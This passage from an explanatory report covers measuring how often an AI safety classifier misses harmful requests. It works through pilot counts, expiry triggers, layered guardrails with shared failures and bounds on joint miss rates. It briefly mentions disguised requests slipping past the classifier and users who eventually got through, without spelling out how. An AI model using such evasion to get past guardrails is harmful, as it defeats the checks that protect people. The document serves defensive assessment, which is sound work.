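| Exclusions | 90 staff tests (5 misses), 50 repeated attempts (2 misses), 40 demands on version 1 (1 miss) |
| Borrowed records | 46 misses in 1,100 demands at three companies, used as a prior worth about 109 demands |
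| Estimate | 3.0%, with a 90% interval of 1.2% to 5.4% |
| False blocks | About 1% of harmless conversations |
| Not covered | Users who keep trying (3 of 60 accounts eventually got through), organised attacks |
| Valid until | Six months after the pilot, or an earlier change to the classifier, the users, the kinds of input or the reviewers' instructions |

Zhao would judge such a record by whether other assessors could reconstruct the same claim from it. Another analyst could recalculate the 7.7% and the 3.0% from this table and the three companies' separate counts. Anyone who distrusts the borrowed records can ignore them and use the supplier's own bound.

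A shorter version of this report could mislead readers even if its numbers were correct. The supplier's marketing department might write, "Our classifier blocks 98% of requests for dangerous substances, according to a review of 40,000 conversations." The classifier did block 59 of 60 demands, and staff did read 40,000 conversations, but only 60 of those conversations count towards the 98%. A reader who took 40,000 as the sample size would put the miss rate between about 1.5% and 1.8%, when the exact interval from the supplier's record is 0.04% to 8.9%. The sentence also leaves out the false blocks and the users who got through on a later attempt.

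A short version can still be fair. It could read, "In a six-week pilot, version 2 missed 1 of 60 first attempts. Combining this result with records from similar guardrails, we estimate that it misses 3% of first attempts, and probably between 1% and 5%."

### When the statement expires

The statement needs a fixed expiry date because users' habits can change gradually, without any event that would prompt a review. The supplier's six months is a judgement and can't be derived from the formulas in the earlier sections. Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller assessments, which takes less work than repeating the whole pilot after every release.

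Some changes should end the statement early, though they affect different parts of the evidence:

- **The guardrail changes.** Retraining or a new threshold makes the old miss count unreliable, as the results on model updates showed. The company can rerun its stored conversations.
- **The users change.** A launch in another country alters the operational profile. Miss rates for each kind of request may still hold, in which case the analyst only has to reweight them.
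- **The reference judgement changes.** If reviewers get new instructions, they can judge a sample of old conversations again to find out how far the measured miss rate has moved.

Changes elsewhere in the system can also make an estimate out of date. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a way to combine safeguards on AI agents. They note that after an update to the underlying language model, the structure of their calculation still holds, but analysts must re-estimate its probabilities. For example, a new chatbot model would not affect the supplier's separate classifier, but it would invalidate any estimate of how often the chatbot answers the harmful requests that the classifier misses.

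A numerical trigger is easier to enforce than a general promise to review. In the red-team example, the classifier stopped meeting a 5% target once disguised requests made up about 14% of demands. The supplier's staff now read mainly blocked conversations, and the classifier misses a larger share of disguised requests than of other harmful ones. When 14% of all demands are disguised, only about 10% of the harmful conversations it blocks will be. The supplier should therefore trigger a review when disguised requests reach 10% of blocked harmful conversations.

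### Several guardrails in one calculation

Companies often use more than one guardrail and want to know how often a harmful request gets past all of them. In the process industries, engineers answer similar questions with *layer-of-protection analysis*. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the basic formula:

frequency of the hazardous event = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × …

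Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each protection layer fails on demand. Suppose the supplier adds a second classifier that reads the same messages, and each classifier misses 4% of demands. Multiplying the two miss rates gives a combined rate of 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. The supplier receives about 520 first attempts a year, so it would expect fewer than one a year to get past both.

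Jahanian stresses that the layers must be independent of each other and of the initiating event. Guardrails can easily violate both conditions. Two classifiers may receive text from the same extraction service, follow the same written policy or come from the same base model. Bensalem and colleagues add that even different language models share much of their training data. Guardrails are also not independent of the initiating event if an attacker words a request to get past them.

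Engineers call failures of this kind *common-cause failures*. The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to include them. It assumes that a fraction β of each guardrail's misses come from a shared cause that defeats both, and that the rest are independent. If both guardrails have miss rate q, the probability that both miss is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With β at 10% and q at 4%, the probability that both guardrails miss is 0.40% + 0.13%, or 0.53%. This is more than three times the 0.16% for fully independent guardrails, even though 90% of each guardrail's misses are independent.

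| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Probability that both miss | Expected per year in 520 first attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.53% | 2.8 |
| 25% | 1.09% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 2.04% | 10.6 |
| 100% | 4.00% | 20.8 |

When shared misses make up most of the joint miss rate, fixing their cause would lower that rate much more than reducing independent misses or adding another classifier. In the 10% row, halving each classifier's independent misses lowers the joint rate only from 0.53% to 0.43%, and adding a third classifier with the same shared weakness would leave it just above 0.40%.

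If the analyst knows what the guardrails share, a *fault tree*, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the event, is better than a guessed β. Jahanian recommends fault trees when layers depend on each other. The shared part appears once, as a separate component. For example, if the extraction service fails on 0.4% of demands and each classifier independently misses 3.6% of the rest, the result is again 0.53%. Jahanian's own method for systems with shared parts lists every combination of working and failed subsystems, which came to 1,024 for a road tunnel with ten subsystems.

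Two guardrails can miss the same requests even if they have no parts in common, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose both classifiers have the miss rates from the red-team example: 1% for plain requests and 30% for disguised ones, or 2.45% overall when 5% of requests are disguised. Multiplying gives 0.06%. But even if their misses are independent within each kind of request, the correct figure is

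0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.30² = 0.46%

This is nearly eight times as high, and almost all of it comes from disguised requests. If every user disguised their requests, the joint miss rate would be 9%. Analysts should therefore multiply miss rates within each kind of demand and then average over the operational profile. Even the resulting estimate will be too low if some disguised requests are harder to catch than others.

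### Bounds that hold without independence

An analyst who doesn't know how much two guardrails' misses overlap can still bound how often both miss the same input. This joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two individual rates, so two guardrails that each miss 4% have a joint miss rate of at most 4%. It could be as low as zero, because each might catch everything the other misses. If a company needs a guaranteed figure, it can't claim a rate below 4%, the same as for one guardrail, until someone measures how often the two fail together.

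The most useful measurement is how often the second guardrail misses a request that the first has missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The joint miss rate is the first classifier's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the requests the first missed, whether or not the two are independent. Suppose the first classifier misses 4% of requests, and reviewers have found ten of those misses. If the second classifier blocks six of the ten, its miss rate on them is 40%, so the joint rate is 4% × 40%, or 1.6%. That is ten times the 0.16% calculated by assuming independence. With only ten requests, the 95% interval for the 40% runs from 12% to 74%, which puts the joint rate between about 0.5% and 3%.

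The company can test this offline by running the second classifier on stored conversations. The overlap may be large, since the automated judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shared many weaknesses. However, those judges were labelling the results of attacks, not acting as guardrails.

Bensalem and colleagues consider a different arrangement, in which every layer has to work. In their example, a care-home robot has one layer that checks its plan against instructions and policy, another that checks that its surroundings are suitable, and a third that controls its movements. They assign these layers illustrative success probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. In the worst case, the layers' failures never coincide, so the robot is safe 100 − 5 − 10 − 8 = 77% of the time. Any overlap between failures would raise that figure.

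Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 78.7% chance that all three components work. If their failures share a cause, this figure is too pessimistic, because failures that coincide affect fewer occasions. For guardrails that back each other up, a shared cause makes the product too optimistic. An analyst therefore has to know which arrangement applies before calling an assumption of independence conservative.

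The paper also gives a formula that uses the probability of each pair of layers failing together. With 2% for each of the three pairs, the formula gives 83%, which the paper calls a lower bound. But the paper's exact figure for the same inputs is 82.6%, so 83% cannot be a lower bound. It is an upper bound, because adding back all three overlaps cancels the deduction for occasions when all three layers fail. Adding back only two of the overlaps gives a valid lower bound of 81%.

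Another formula in the paper multiplies the probabilities that each layer works given that the earlier ones did, which gives 95% × 94% × 96%, or 85.7%. This differs from the exact figure of 82.6%, which it should equal, because the illustrative inputs contradict each other. The 94% implies that the first two layers fail together 4.3% of the time, not 2%. Anyone who combines assumed probabilities from different places should check them for conflicts.

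### How errors reach the final figure

In a calculation that multiplies probabilities, doubling the miss rate doubles the result. Suppose the supplier's chatbot answers 20% of the harmful requests that the classifier misses. The number of harmful answers a year to first attempts is then

520 × miss rate × 0.20

This gives 3.1 at the estimate of 3.0%, and 1.2 to 5.6 across the 90% interval. The 20% has to come from requests that the classifier missed, because a disguise that misleads the classifier may also mislead the chatbot.

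Errors can look smaller when analysts state them as changes in a high success rate. In the care-home example, lowering the middle layer's success rate from 94% to 90% reduces the probability of safe operation from 85.7% to 82.1%, but it raises the probability of failure from 14.3% to 17.9%, an increase of a quarter.

Whether the supplier needs to report a range depends on the decision. If it can accept ten harmful answers a year, the whole interval is below the limit and the single figure of 3.1 is enough. If it can accept only four, the estimate is below the limit but the upper part of the interval is above it, so managers need to see the range. A range is also necessary when reasonable assumptions give very different answers, as with the values of β in the table. When the data cannot distinguish between these assumptions, Zhao recommends giving a conservative bound or stating that the evidence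 does not support the claim.

When several inputs are uncertain, multiplying their upper bounds exaggerates the risk. Suppose each of three inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, at 90% confidence. Multiplying the three upper bounds gives eight times the central estimate. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 95% upper bound on the product is about 3.3 times the central estimate, because all three inputs are unlikely to be too low by a factor of two at once.

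The same calculation shows where better data would help. If the miss rate is uncertain by a factor of two and the chance that a user acts on the answer is uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 11. Knowing the miss rate exactly would only reduce this to a factor of ten, so the supplier would learn more by studying what users do with harmful answers than by running another pilot.

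Multiplying single estimates can also make the risk look too low. Suppose the supplier uses two classifiers of the same type and applies one miss-rate estimate to both. The estimate is 2.5% based on the supplier's own records alone and the Jeffreys prior, and squaring it before rounding gives 0.060%. But if the true rate is higher than 2.5%, it is higher for both classifiers. Averaging the square over all plausible miss rates gives 0.099%, about two-thirds more, even if their misses are otherwise independent.

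### Whether to give a number at all

Some safety engineers think that such calculations don't suit machine learning. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that the parts of a machine can fail at random, at rates engineers have measured, whereas software fails systematically, because of its design. Engineers therefore usually justify a safety integrity level for software by the rigour of its development. Khlaaf argues that many of the techniques they use for this do not transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also thinks the novel failures of these systems cannot be quantified the way control system failures have been.

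Zhao argues that probability can still apply to systematic failures because assessors do not know which inputs will make the software fail or which inputs users will send. Nobody can predict which texts the supplier's classifier will receive next month, but if they resemble those in the pilot, 1 miss in 60 is evidence about the classifier's future miss rate.

Khlaaf's objection is much stronger for attacks nobody has seen yet, such as the published method that raised the year's miss rate to 27% in the earlier illustration. A wider interval around the 3.0% would not account for such attacks, because the pilot's 60 demands do not show how often people will discover new methods.

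Khlaaf's own framework still uses rough likelihoods. Khlaaf rates one example hazard, biased text from a language model, as "occasional", a band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If the supplier used that band for misses per demand, its interval of 1.2% to 5.4% would fit inside. The supplier's data are therefore good enough for a coarse scale, at least for ordinary use. Khlaaf also recommends defining a system's intended operating conditions before assessing its risks, as the supplier's statement does.

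A company can also reduce risk without estimating it. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, collect more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields for situations where people cannot list every hazard or where attackers adapt. One is fail-safe design. The supplier's chatbot currently continues unchecked when the classifier times out. The supplier could prevent the misses this causes, however often they occur, by making the chatbot stop instead.

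The supplier can use these numbers to choose between strategies. If the classifier is unavailable for 0.5% of conversations, stopping those conversations would prevent about three misses a year among first attempts, but it would also interrupt about 200 conversations every six weeks, nearly all of them harmless. A second classifier might prevent more misses but could wrongly block another 400 conversations every six weeks. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safety systems can create new kinds of failure, as in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They also expect risk managers to rely more on probabilities as data accumulate, so their approach does not rule out using the supplier's estimate.

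Other researchers would keep the numbers but separate randomness from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The *Belief* that a star will come up is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. The *Plausibility* is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. A probability based only on the sides you have seen would be 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much you do not know.

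Suppose the supplier adds voice messages, expects 10% of harmful requests to arrive that way, and has no data on how well the classifier handles them. If we treat the 3.0% miss rate as known for typed requests, the Belief that the next demand will be a miss is 0.9 × 3.0%, or 2.7%. The Plausibility is 2.7% + 10%, or 12.7%. Lohn's formula for turning these into a single probability gives 3.0% again, so the untested voice messages have no effect on the result.

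Here Belief and Plausibility are a good way to report what the supplier does not know, but ordinary probability can also report it. An analyst who lets the miss rate for voice messages vary from 0% to 100% gets the same range, 2.7% to 12.7%. Combining sources is harder because standard rules can give very different results. In Lohn's example, two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20% and claim no ignorance. One rule gives a combined Plausibility of 4.2%, and another gives 32%. Lohn calls such differences an important shortcoming. Lohn is writing about existential risk from AI, where data are very scarce, and accepts that probability often suits events with plenty of records, such as cyber intrusions. Guardrails with a few dozen demands fall between these two cases.

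Risk modellers want explicit estimates despite these difficulties. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a description of how harm could happen can support decisions about trade-offs only if someone also estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. They ask modellers to state uncertainties and dependencies, and to update the model with evaluations, incidents and red-team results.

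An explicit estimate also makes predictions that can turn out wrong. Under the supplier's posterior, the next 60 first attempts have about a 2% chance of producing six or more misses. If reviewers found six, the supplier would have good reason to doubt its estimate. A claim that the classifier is "robust" would be much harder to refute. But the estimate is easier to correct than a verbal assurance only if someone looks for the misses. The supplier stopped reading all conversations after the pilot, and collecting another 60 first attempts in the same way would take six more weeks of full review.

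Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. The supplier could do the same by requiring a member of staff to approve any answer that names one of a short list of the most dangerous substances, however low the estimated miss rate. Engineers can check such a simple rule directly, although it will not catch a substance described without its name. For everything else, the supplier would still rely on its classifier and the 3.0% estimate.
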